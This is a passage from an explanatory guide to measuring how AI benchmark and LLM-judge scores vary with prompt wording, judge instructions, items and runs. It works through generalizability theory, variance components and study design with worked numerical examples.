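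These studies make a strong case that faulty scoring causes much of the most extreme variation, but some sensitivity remains. On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues' mechanical method examined probabilities while the language model read written answers, so some of the improvement may come from letting the models write their answers. Individual answers were also less stable than the averages. When people marked a sample of the answers, all 12 templates gave the same result on 73 percent of questions overall, but on only 52 percent of GPQA questions. Gemma 2 presumably guessed at many of these difficult science questions, and any change in the prompt can change a guess. *Brittlebench* allowed free-form reasoning before the final answer, and word-level errors still lowered the two commercial models' scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points.

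Poorly chosen variants can also inflate the estimates. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) identifies prompts that omit the task instructions or the list of permitted labels as a main cause of measured sensitivity. Comparing such a prompt with a complete one measures the effect of missing information. *Knowledge without Wisdom* used three established prompting strategies, and the prompt facet contributed little variance compared with other sources.

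### Judge instructions

Open-ended answers need a judge, and the judge's instructions are also a prompt. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied these instructions on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six language models answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified every answer as harmful or not under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm, but they differed in whether the judge assessed each claim separately or the answer as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

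The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Within a single combination, rewording alone changed this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the overall range was only 2.1 points.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate swung by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so their swing alone could move the average harmful rate by about ten points, while the other six categories together could move it by less than three. The instructions probably didn't specify how closely an answer may follow a protected text. If so, a clearer rule would help more than averaging over many wordings. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study shows that the verdicts depend on the instructions, but not which set of instructions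 is most accurate.

An evaluator with a small budget could begin by reading raw outputs and re-scoring them with a second parser. For open-ended answers, the evaluator could then re-score the stored answers with a second set of judge instructions. Next, the evaluator could vary the prompts in the ways that users' own prompts differ from those in the test, such as spelling mistakes, and then try tidy paraphrases. The order should change with the claim, since a company that writes every prompt itself can ignore users' spelling. Different tasks and agent software are also likely to affect results, but checking them usually takes a new test instead of new versions of an old one.

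### Building the variants

Building variants starts with a list of what must stay the same across them. For a question, the list contains the correct answer and every fact needed to reach it. For a judge's instructions, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* requires the same rubric, rating scale and descriptions of each level. The hospital group's list would include the medicine, the dose, the timing and anything else the patient is taking.

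The group should start with real wordings, which it could collect by asking former patients to type the questions they once phoned in. Language models produce paraphrases quickly, but Romanou and colleagues warn that these may be easier to answer, because they standardize the language and models may be biased towards model-written text. In their tests, paraphrasing hardly lowered the open-weight models' accuracy and sometimes raised it. A hospital that relied on machine paraphrases could therefore conclude that wording makes no difference without having tested how patients write. Artificial variants are still useful for covering conditions the real wordings miss, such as different answer formats or spelling mistakes at the rate found in real messages.

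Automatic edits need limits because a small change can produce a sensible question with a different answer. *Brittlebench* kept typing errors out of equations, and the hospital should protect numbers, words such as "not", and some drug names. A few wrong letters can turn hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

People should then check the variants. In *Brittlebench*, three experts compared 35 pairs of original and altered questions per benchmark for each of the four riskiest kinds of edit, judging whether the edit had removed or changed crucial information. A language model did the same for 2,400 pairs and found only five failures, including cases where an edit had broken up "greater than" or deleted a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities. This implies that 99.8 percent of variants keep their meaning, which may be too high. The language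 model agreed with the experts on 94 percent of pairs and flagged almost nothing, so most of the disagreements were probably variants that an expert would have rejected.

The researchers had raters score the paraphrases on a five-point quality scale, and mixed in about 5 percent deliberately bad ones to check that the raters used the low end. The hospital could apply a stricter test by having two pharmacists answer each variant from the handbook without seeing the original question. If their answers match the key, the variant still has the same correct answer as the original.

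The group has to set its rule for discarding variants before the system answers any of them. For example, it might drop a variant whenever either pharmacist's answer differs from the key, replace it with the next one on the list, and report how many it dropped. If it sets the rule afterward, people tend to discard the variants that produced low scores, which makes the system look more stable than it is.

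### Crossed and nested designs

In a *crossed* design, every condition of one facet occurs with every condition of another. Zhang's main study is crossed because the judge applied all 12 sets of instructions to every answer. In a *nested* design, each condition of one facet has its own set of conditions of another. Paraphrases are nested in questions because the third paraphrase of a question about aspirin has no counterpart among the paraphrases of a question about insulin. Answer formats can be crossed with questions because every question can use the same set of formats.

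A crossed design can distinguish a format that makes every question harder from one that makes only some questions harder. A design with nested paraphrases can't do this, because each paraphrase occurs with only one question. But nesting lets an evaluator cover many more wordings on the same budget. Full crossing soon becomes expensive. With 200 questions, five wordings, three runs and three judges, it requires 3,000 answers and 9,000 verdicts.

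Zhang also ran a supplementary study with three judge models, each given different instructions, and notes that this design does not cleanly separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. To show the problem, the last column below gives Sonnet's average results in the main study for the same instructions.

| Instructions | Judge in the supplementary study | Average harmful rate | Sonnet with the same instructions |
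|---|---|---|---|
| Separate claims, wordings 1 and 2 | Sonnet | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Whole answer, wordings 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Both types, wording 3 | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

With the same instructions, Sonnet called more answers harmful than either of the other judges. The supplementary results alone make Sonnet look the most lenient and GLM-5 the strictest, but GLM-5's high rate came with the third wordings, which also made Sonnet stricter.

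Evaluators also need *replication*, which means repeating an observation with all its recorded conditions unchanged. Without it, they can't tell whether a result changed because of the wording or by chance. The system described earlier, with 20 coin-flip questions in a 200-question benchmark, would give different results on about ten questions between two identical runs. An evaluator who ran each of two wordings once might attribute those ten changes to the wording. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains that with one trial per system and item, no statistical method can separate a system's particular weakness on an item from chance. Anand used three runs for this reason. The simplest precaution is to run the original wording twice and use the number of changed answers as a baseline.

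A *hidden facet* is a condition that never varies in a study, so the data contain no information about its effect. Mehta limited every answer to 24 tokens, perhaps fifteen to twenty words. One of the five formats asked for reasoning before the answer, and we can't tell from the study how well it would have done with more space. In Zhang's main study, the judge model is a hidden facet. The judge was always Sonnet, which was also one of the six models being judged. If a condition assumed to be fixed changes during a study, its effect can also be mistaken for that of another condition. For example, if staff test tidy questions on Monday and misspelled ones on Friday, a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of spelling. Mixing tidy and misspelled questions in random order prevents this.

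To find hidden facets, an evaluator can list every setting and ask whether the claim is meant to cover other values of it. Berriche and colleagues provide a starting list of nine. Two concern the prompt (its template and its chat formatting), and three concern how the model generates its answer (the sampling settings, the length limit and the sequences that end an output). The other four are the rule for finding the answer, the rule for scoring it, how unreadable answers are treated in the total, and how separate results are combined into one score.

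### Reading a first check

The *score range* is the highest score across the variants minus the lowest. It tends to grow with the number of variants, even when the choice of variant doesn't affect the score. If scores vary only by chance and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected range is about 2.3 points for two variants and 6.5 points for twelve. Zhang's ranges over 12 sets of instructions are therefore not directly comparable with Mehta's over five formats.

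An evaluator can use a rank correlation to check whether systems keep their order across variants. *Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of systems that two variants put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2. Zhang's average tau was 0.89, so on average two sets of instructions put about 5.5 percent of pairs in opposite orders, or less than one of the 15 pairs that six models form.

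In *Brittlebench*, a single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases, but that figure counts even a single swap between adjacent models, which leaves the paper's measure, Spearman's rank correlation, at 0.94. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 when the prompts contained no worked examples.

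Rank correlations also depend on which systems are compared. On GPQA, with a language model as judge, Hua and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 across all seven models but only 0.50 across the four open-weight ones. A buyer choosing among similar systems should calculate the correlation for just those systems.

Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, a method called bootstrapping. In 83.6 percent of the samples, whether GLM-5 or Sonnet looked safer depended on the set of instructions. That figure sounds worse than the original results, in which GLM-5 looked less safe under nine sets, equal under one, and safer under two by at most 1.8 points. The reversals were mostly among models in the middle of the ranking, and DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 sets.

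Scores and rankings can hold steady while individual answers change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that comparing the best and worst templates for a whole dataset misses more than half of the sensitivity to templates, because much of it comes from how particular templates interact with particular questions. An evaluator should therefore also count the changed answers and compare that count with the baseline from repeated runs.

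Many evaluators finish by testing whether the difference between two variants is statistically significant. A small study can miss a large effect, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that wording doesn't matter. Suppose the hospital puts 200 questions to its assistant in tidy English and again with spelling mistakes. The assistant gets 14 right only in the tidy version and 8 right only in the misspelled one, so its accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The standard error of this paired difference is √(14 + 8 − 6²/200) / 200, or about 2.3 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 1.6 points to a fall of 7.6. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the true fall could still be more than seven points.

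An *equivalence test* assumes that the difference is unacceptably large unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference in either direction. At the usual 5 percent level, the result passes if the whole 90 percent interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the hospital's result fails because the interval runs from a rise of 0.8 to a fall of 6.8. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a fall of 1.3 to a fall of 4.7. The two versions would then be equivalent within the margin, even though the difference would also be statistically significant. A hospital that worries only about falls can test that side alone.

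The margin should depend on the decision being made. If the hospital is choosing between two assistants that are four points apart, a five-point margin for spelling is too wide. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly advises including effects in a statistical model if they change the conclusion, whether or not they are significant. Some researchers use a general cut-off instead. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) accepts a judge's consistency if a measure of spread in its ratings has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.1 across prompt variants. If the hospital applied this cut-off to accuracy, it would accept an assistant that averaged 90 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings.

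## Estimating how much each condition changes the scores

A score range shows that results change with the prompt, but not how much of the change comes from an interaction that could alter the ranking. Generalizability theory measures this by treating each score as a sum of effects and estimating how much each effect varies.

### Three systems and three prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests three systems under the same three prompts and gets these percentages:

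| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 83 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| System B | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| System C | 72 | 71 | 67 | 70 |
| Average | 77 | 75 | 73 | 75 |

The linear model for one score is:

score = overall average + system effect + prompt effect + remainder

A system's effect is its average minus the overall average, which gives +5 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C. The prompt effects are +2, 0 and −2. The predicted score for A under prompt 1 is therefore 75 + 5 + 2 = 82. A scored 83, so the remainder is +1. Across the three prompts, the remainders are +1, −1 and 0 for A, −1, 0 and +1 for B, and 0, +1 and −1 for C. They include both the interaction between system and prompt and any chance variation in the run.

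The squared remainders add up to 6. Each row and column of remainders must sum to zero, so only (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 of the nine can vary freely. Dividing the sum by these 4 *degrees of freedom* gives a variance of 6 / 4 = 1.5.

The three system averages (80, 75 and 70) have a variance of (25 + 0 + 25) / 2 = 25. Some of that variance comes from the remainders, which don't fully cancel when averaged over three prompts. An average of three scores contains a third of the remainder variance, or 0.5, so the variance component for systems is 25 − 0.5 = 24.5. The prompt averages have a variance of 4, and subtracting the same 0.5 gives a variance component of 3.5 for prompts.

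Statistical software usually presents this as an analysis of variance. A *mean square* is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. For systems, it equals the variance of the system averages multiplied by three, the number of scores in each average.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 150 | 2 | 75 | (75 − 1.5) / 3 = 24.5 |
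| Prompts | 24 | 2 | 12 | (12 − 1.5) / 3 = 3.5 |
| Interaction and residual | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Stanford AIMS Lab explains why the formulas in the last column work. Over many such studies, the mean square for systems would average the remainder variance plus three times the system variance. The analyst puts the observed mean squares into that equation and solves for the system variance. The square roots of the variance components are easier to interpret because they are in percentage points, with 4.9 for systems, 1.9 for prompts and 1.2 for the remainder.

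### Ranking and level

The prompt component tests the invariance law that the general level of scores does not depend on the prompt. The interaction between systems and prompts tests whether the differences between systems stay the same across prompts. Which of the two counts as error depends on how the scores are used.

*Relative error* affects a system's standing among the others. For a score from one prompt, its variance is the 1.5 for interaction and residual. *Absolute error* affects the score itself, so it also includes the prompt component, for a total of 5. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

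- For ranking, the generalizability coefficient is 24.5 / (24.5 + 1.5) = 0.94.
- For level, the *index of dependability* is 24.5 / (24.5 + 5) = 0.83.

The coefficient for level is lower because an easy prompt raises every score without changing the order of the systems. In the table, A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C under all three prompts. But if a company uses only systems that score at least 75, B passes under prompts 1 and 2 and fails under prompt 3.

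The same thing happens in the earlier essay example, where the coefficient for ranking students was 0.74. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives a coefficient of 0.68 for judging students' level. It is lower because differences in difficulty between prompts add 0.02 to the error variance and differences in strictness between raters add 0.01.

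Messing gives an example of each use from AI evaluation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, so it uses relative error. For the safety benchmark AILuminate, which grades each system against a standard, the relevant error is absolute. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang use only the coefficient for level in their study of school writing, because they want to know how well pupils write at different stages of development.

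Prompt effects cancel in a comparison only if every system gets the same prompts. If A's developer reports A's score under prompt 1 and C's developer reports C's score under prompt 3, the gap is 83 − 67 = 16 points, although their averages differ by 10. NCME notes that relative error is as large as absolute error when each object has its own set of conditions. Scores in two companies' announcements often come from different conditions in this way.

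### Why three systems are too few

The system component of 24.5 is estimated from only three averages. If the evaluator had replaced C with a system that scored five points higher, the averages would have been 80, 75 and 75, and the component would have fallen to 7.8. Assuming normally distributed effects, the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to nearly 1,000 for the system component, and from 0.55 to almost 1 for the ranking coefficient of 0.94. The prompt component of 3.5 is just as uncertain, because it also comes from three averages.

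Adding more systems narrows the interval for the system variance only slowly. Anand had 42 systems, and the interval was still wider than the estimate. The smallest difference the benchmark could detect between two systems was much more certain, with an interval of roughly 7 percent either side, because it depends only on the error components. Anand therefore treats that difference as the main result and reports the coefficient as an interval. In the invented table, the smallest detectable difference between two systems under one shared prompt is 1.96 × √(2 × 1.5), or 3.4 points.

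### Adding items and judges

Most evaluations of open-ended answers also vary the questions and the judges. If every system answers every item under every prompt, and every judge scores every answer, the model becomes:

score = overall average + system + prompt + item + judge + interactions + residual

There are now four main effects, six two-factor interactions, four three-factor interactions and one four-factor interaction. With repeated runs, the residual is the variation between runs under the same recorded conditions. The table lists the main effects and two-factor interactions, except the system effect, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

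| Component | What a large value means | The invariance law it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some prompts raise every system's score. | The level of scores does not depend on the prompt. |
| Item | Some questions are harder for every system. | The level does not depend on which questions the test includes. |
| Judge | Some judges are more lenient towards every system. | The level does not depend on the judge. |
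| System × prompt | A prompt suits some systems better than others. | Differences between systems do not depend on the prompt. |
| System × item | Systems do well on different questions. | Differences between systems do not depend on the questions. |
| System × judge | A judge favors some systems. | Differences between systems do not depend on the judge. |
| Prompt × item | A prompt makes some questions harder and others easier. | A question's relative difficulty does not depend on the prompt. |
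| Prompt × judge | A judge is stricter with answers written under some prompts. | A judge's relative strictness does not depend on the prompt. |
| Item × judge | A judge is stricter on some questions than on others. | A judge's relative strictness does not depend on the question. |
| Residual | Identical conditions give different scores. | Repeating an observation does not change the score. |

Any interaction that includes the system adds to relative error, and so does the residual. The other error components shift all systems together, so they add only to absolute error. In a system × item × judge interaction, for example, a judge is unusually generous to one system on one question, which can affect the ranking.

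Nobody expects all these laws to hold for single observations, since questions differ in difficulty. We can use the variance components to estimate how much variation will remain after averaging. In Anand's data, differences between systems made up only 4.1 to 4.5 percent of the variance in single scores on two sets of open-ended questions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. A benchmark can still distinguish between systems, because it averages many scores and much of the other variance comes from effects that all systems share.

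### Judges who disagree about the same answers

Messing used this kind of model to study safety labels from AILuminate, which covers hazards such as hate speech and violent crime. Four AI models answered 36 prompts, producing 141 usable answers. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then judged whether each answer was safe. Each judge rated every answer eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls.

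The interaction between answer and judge made up 43.9 percent of the variance in single labels for the 141 answers, so the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Variation between repeated calls and other unmodeled differences made up about 28 percent, and consistent differences between answers made up about 18 percent. Prompt wording accounted for less than 5 percent, even including its interaction with the answers. Around 94 percent of the labels were "safe", and the judges disagreed mainly on a few borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate.

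The shares are very different for the overall safe rate than for single labels. Differences in general strictness between judges are the largest source of uncertainty in the overall rate, making up 43.8 percent of its variance. Messing's figures imply that they account for less than 1 percent of the variance in single labels. The item-by-judge interaction makes up only 16.7 percent of the variance in the overall rate, because a judge's disagreements over particular answers largely cancel over 141 answers, while a strict judge is strict throughout. An evaluator who quotes a share therefore has to say whether it refers to the variance in single scores or in their average.

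The two kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. If one judge is generally too strict, Messing suggests recalibrating or removing it. If judges disagree about particular answers, people should look at those answers, because the variance model can't show which judge is right.

In a test with 24 of the items and nine judges in three groups, Messing found that more capable judges did not agree more. The item-by-judge share was 60.6 percent for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 28.3 percent for three open-weight models and 23.8 percent for the original three judges. Messing concludes that differences in capability do not explain the disagreement. The result supports that conclusion, but the sample was small. The original judges' share was much higher in the full study, at 43.9 percent, so the share depends heavily on which answers the sample contains.

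Messing acknowledges that the model also leaves out the interaction between the judge and the system that wrote the answer. The study therefore shows that the choice of judge changes safety labels and safe rates, but not how much it would change the ranking of the four AI models.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

An evaluator with one judge, one prompt and one temperature usually bases the confidence interval on the spread between items. That interval does not include the effect of having chosen this judge or this prompt. Messing tested the consequences in three sets of data, each with 45 combinations of prompt, temperature and model. For each combination, he checked whether the 95 percent interval contained the average over all the combinations. (For the multiple-choice questions, he did this separately for each model under test.)

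| Data | Usual interval contains the average | Interval that includes the other components |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 93% | 93% |
| Safety labels | 80% | 93% |
| Ideology ratings from 1 to 5 | 49% | 93% |

Collecting more items can make this worse. In the invented table, prompt 1 raises every score by 2 points. With a few dozen questions, the interval is probably wide enough to include the average over all prompts, but with thousands it shrinks around a value that is 2 points too high. In Messing's simulation, the usual interval contained the right value 45 percent of the time with 20 items but only 5 percent with 2,000. He made the prompt, judge and temperature effects similar in size to show the problem clearly, so real figures will often be less extreme. When he resampled votes and judgments from Chatbot Arena, the usual interval did reasonably well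 with 100 matches, but its coverage fell to 78 percent with 2,000.

For a company that will always use one judge with one prompt, both facets are fixed and the usual interval is fine.

Some published intervals are even narrower because they count only variation between repeated runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, uses such intervals, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials of 17 models with six scaffolds and estimated that the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. When he included this interaction and the variation between tasks, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

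Widening the interval doesn't help when the average itself has no useful meaning. Messing also had three judges compare pairs of answers for ideology. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku chose answer A in 5 to 15 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 22 to 34 percent and Gemini in 55 to 71 percent. The overall average was 34 percent, which describes neither Haiku nor Gemini. Even the wider interval contained this average only 31 percent of the time. Messing left this task out of the comparison because the evaluator first has to find out why the judges disagree so much.

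### Right-or-wrong scores

Many scores take only two values, such as correct and incorrect. The analyst can model the probability of a correct answer directly, as Messing mostly does, or model its *logit*. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). NIST's mixed models for benchmark accuracy typically use the logit.

The choice of scale can change the results considerably. In Messing's safety data, the item-by-judge interaction was 44 percent of the variance on the probability scale and 87 percent on the logit scale, because logits stretch differences near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 98 to 99.8 percent multiplies the odds by about ten, as does a rise from 50 to 91 percent, so the two are equally large in logits. With 94 percent of labels "safe", many probabilities were close to the end of the scale. In a task where judges compared pairs of answers, the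 results were less lopsided, and the interaction was 37.8 percent on one scale and 37.5 percent on the other.

The 87 percent figure shouldn't be taken too literally. Analysts conventionally fix the residual variance of a logit model at π²/3, or about 3.3. That was 1.8 percent of the total in the safety data, which implies that the interaction had a standard deviation of more than 12 logits. A change of one standard deviation would then multiply the odds by over 100,000. The judges probably gave the same label almost every time they saw a given answer, and such data can't distinguish a true probability of 99.9 percent from one of 99.9999 percent. A safer conclusion is that the interaction is the largest component, which is true on both scales.

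The scale can determine whether an invariance law holds. Suppose a new prompt adds one logit to the performance of each of two systems, moving the weaker one from 50 to 73 percent and the stronger one from 90 to 96. There is no interaction between prompt and system in logits, but there is one in percentage points, because the gap between the systems shrinks from 40 to 23.

The probability scale is better for most practical claims. A hospital, for example, cares what percentage of patients get a wrong answer. Messing considers a linear model of probabilities adequate when rates are between 30 and 70 percent, and recommends checking the results with a logit model when rates are more extreme. The logit scale suits questions about ability and difficulty, especially when some systems score close to 100 percent and have little room to improve. The evaluator should report which scale was used along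 with the shares.

### Shares that depend on the systems tested

If the three systems in the invented table had averaged 76, 75 and 74, with the same prompt effects and remainders, the system component would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The ranking coefficient would fall from 0.94 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. It would fall because the systems' averages are closer together and so harder to tell apart, even though the prompts would be as consistent as before.

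This happens in practice whenever evaluators compare only the leading models. Anand's full set included systems based on models from 2024, which differed a lot from current ones. With only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems fell to between 1.9 and 4.2 percent on three of the four question sets.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same problem when the object of measurement is an answer and the language model is the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists, and 4.72 percent of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no scores, was 0.52 both for the model's verdicts and for the correct verdicts, which by construction contained no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more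 in quality.

Zhu therefore objects to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. A good judge could fall below that threshold just because the answers were all of similar quality. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the components as standard deviations in points, along with the shares and a description of the systems or answers in the sample.

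### Conditions that occur only once

NCME uses the phrase "the problem of one" for a hidden facet, such as the judge in a study that has only one. The effect of that facet becomes part of other components. If the evaluator in the invented example had used only prompt 1, the scores would have been 83, 76 and 72, with a variance of 31. The variance is 16 under prompt 2 alone and 31 under prompt 3 alone. The average of the three variances is 26, which is the 24.5 for systems plus the 1.5 for the remainder. An evaluator with one prompt would have only one of these variances and couldn't separate it into those two parts.

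The same applies to runs, since each score in the table comes from only one run. Suppose the scores of A, B and C varied between runs as much as those of the earlier system with 20 coin-flip questions, which had a variance of 1.25 squared percentage points. The interaction would then account for only 0.25 of the 1.5. The ranking coefficient would still be 0.94 for a score from one run, but the evaluator would be wrong to say that the prompts favored different systems. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends treating the interaction and the residual as a single term unless the study includes repeated runs.

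### Negative estimates

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't. If the mean square for prompts in the example had been 0.9 instead of 12, the estimated prompt component would have been (0.9 − 1.5) / 3 = −0.2. A negative estimate usually means that the true component is small and the prompt averages happened to be unusually similar in the sample. NCME notes that analysts often set such estimates to zero in later calculations and that larger samples may solve the problem.

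An estimate of zero is not proof that the condition has no effect. In Messing's full study of ideology ratings, which used 54,000 calls, the estimated prompt component was 0.000, but its interval extended to 0.018. That upper limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13 points on the five-point scale, which is small compared with the differences between answers but could matter when comparing two averages that are 0.1 apart. Despite the number of calls, the estimate was based on only five prompts.

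### Three ways to estimate the components

The calculation at the start of this section used *analysis of variance*. Readers can check it by hand, and it doesn't assume normally distributed effects, although the intervals given for three systems did. Stanford AIMS Lab describes it as the method that takes the least work but also the crudest, because it uses only a few summaries of the data. The simple formulas require a complete table with the same number of scores in every cell, and they can produce negative estimates.

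A *mixed model* estimates all the components together, usually by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). REML finds the variances that make the observed pattern of scores most probable, after allowing for the averages, which also have to be estimated. In the R package lme4, the formula for the invented table is `score ~ (1|system) + (1|prompt)`, and the interaction is included in the residual. The estimates are again 24.5, 3.5 and 1.5. Analysis of variance gives the same estimates as a mixed model when the table is complete and no estimate is negative. Where analysis of variance would give a negative number, a mixed model gives zero. Mixed models are more useful when some scores are missing, or when some factors are fixed and others random. Analysts often get intervals by simulating new data from the fitted model and re-estimating the components, as both Anand and Messing did.

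*Bayesian estimation* starts with a prior distribution for each component, which describes how plausible different sizes are before the analyst sees the data. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible those sizes are afterwards. The analyst can calculate the coefficient for many draws from the posterior and report the middle 95 percent of the results as an interval, as *Knowledge without Wisdom* did for its reliability coefficients. A suitable prior also keeps a small component from being estimated as exactly zero. But with three systems, the data hardly limit how large the system component could be, so the upper end of the interval depends mostly on the prior. The analyst should try at least one other reasonable prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

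A mixed model is a sensible default for most AI evaluations, since real data usually have missing scores, for example from refusals or unreadable answers. When no scores are missing, analysis of variance is a good check on its results. A Bayesian model takes more work, and is most worthwhile when a facet has only a few conditions, as is often the case for prompts and judges, because it carries the uncertainty about that facet's variance component into the final coefficient. None of these methods can get as much information from three prompts as from thirty, or estimate the effect of a facet that the study never varied.

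## Deciding how many items, prompts, judges and runs to use

Variance components describe single scores, but a benchmark result is an average over many. In a D study, the evaluator uses the components to project how much error would remain in that average under different designs, before running any of them.

### From components to a design

Suppose one language model scores answers to a benchmark's open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The evaluator will always use this judge, so the judge is fixed, but the claim covers other questions and prompts. Every system answers the same questions under the same prompts. A pilot study gives variance components of 0.40 for systems, 0.20 for the system × prompt interaction, 1.00 for the system × item interaction and 2.00 for the residual, all in squared points.

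A prompt that happens to suit one system might raise its score by half a point. Other prompts will help it less or hold it back, so these effects partly cancel in an average over several prompts. The average of *n* independent effects has one *n*th of the variance of a single effect. The evaluator therefore divides the system × prompt component by the number of prompts, and the system × item component by the number of items. The residual differs from answer to answer, so its divisor is the number of answers:

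relative error variance = 0.20 / prompts + 1.00 / items + 2.00 / (prompts × items)

With one prompt and 100 items, the error variance is 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.23, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.23) = 0.635.

The observed difference between two systems contains the errors of both, so its error variance is twice as large. If the two had the same universe score, and errors were normally distributed, the observed difference would stay within 1.96 standard deviations of zero 95 percent of the time. That limit is the *minimum detectable difference*:

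minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance)

For one prompt and 100 items, it is 1.96 × √0.46, or 1.33 points. The table compares this design with some others.

| Prompts | Items | Answers per system | Error variance | Coefficient | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.230 | 0.635 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.203 | 0.663 | 1.25 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.200 | 0.667 | 1.24 |
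| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.110 | 0.784 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.054 | 0.881 | 0.64 |

Asking ten times as many questions hardly helps, because the 0.20 for the system × prompt interaction stays the same. Using five prompts with 20 questions requires no more answers than the first design and reduces the detectable difference by almost a third. In general, an evaluator can reduce an interaction between the system and another facet only by adding conditions of that facet, not by adding items, unless they limit the claim to one prompt.

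Repeated runs help even less. With one prompt, 100 questions and five runs, the system gives 500 answers, as in the last row of the table, but the detectable difference is still at least 1.28 points. Adding a question reduces every part of the error that repeating a run reduces, and also the system × item part, so it is always the better choice when the two require the same resources.

Adding a judge facet works in the same way. The evaluator divides the system × judge component by the number of judges, and also divides the residual by that number. Anand checked this rule by averaging judges in groups of two and three. The remaining system × judge variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.01. For a claim about a system's level, the evaluator uses the same divisors for the extra components of absolute error.

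The name "minimum detectable difference" slightly overstates what the evaluator can reliably detect. If the true difference between two systems equals that amount, the observed difference will fall below the threshold about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the evaluator needs to replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the figures of 1.33 and 0.64 points to 1.90 and 0.92.

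### Choosing a target

Many researchers aim for a coefficient of 0.8, a figure that comes from textbook advice rather than a calculation of what a particular decision requires. The psychologist Jum Nunnally's *Psychometric Theory* (1978) suggested 0.7 for early research, 0.8 for basic research and at least 0.9 for decisions about individual people. Lance, Butts and Michels, in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, traced four popular statistical cut-offs to the works that researchers cite for them and found that those works only partly support them. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015), an article in a nursing journal, calls it misguided to think that a reliability above 0.8 or 0.9 makes a test precise enough for measuring individuals. To judge that precision, researchers need the standard error of measurement, which is in the same units as the score.

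At a coefficient of 0.8, the error variance is a quarter of the variance between systems. If the errors and the systems' true scores are both normally distributed, about 15 percent of randomly chosen pairs of systems will come out in the wrong order. That could be acceptable in a study of which training methods tend to produce better systems, but a buyer choosing between two systems may want a lower chance of error. The coefficient also depends on how varied the other systems in the study are.

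The detectable difference is the better target for that buyer, who can compare it with the smallest difference that would change the decision. The coefficient is more useful to a researcher who wants to correlate the scores with something else, because unreliable scores weaken correlations. It also allows comparisons between benchmarks with different scales or score ranges.

Suppose the buyer cares about differences of half a point in the invented benchmark. The error variance then has to be at most 0.5² / (2 × 1.96²), or 0.0325. With six prompts, the system × prompt interaction alone contributes 0.20 / 6 = 0.033, so no number of questions is enough. Seven prompts require 325 questions each, or 2,275 answers per system. Ten prompts require only 96 questions each, or 960 answers per system.

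### Benchmarks with a ceiling

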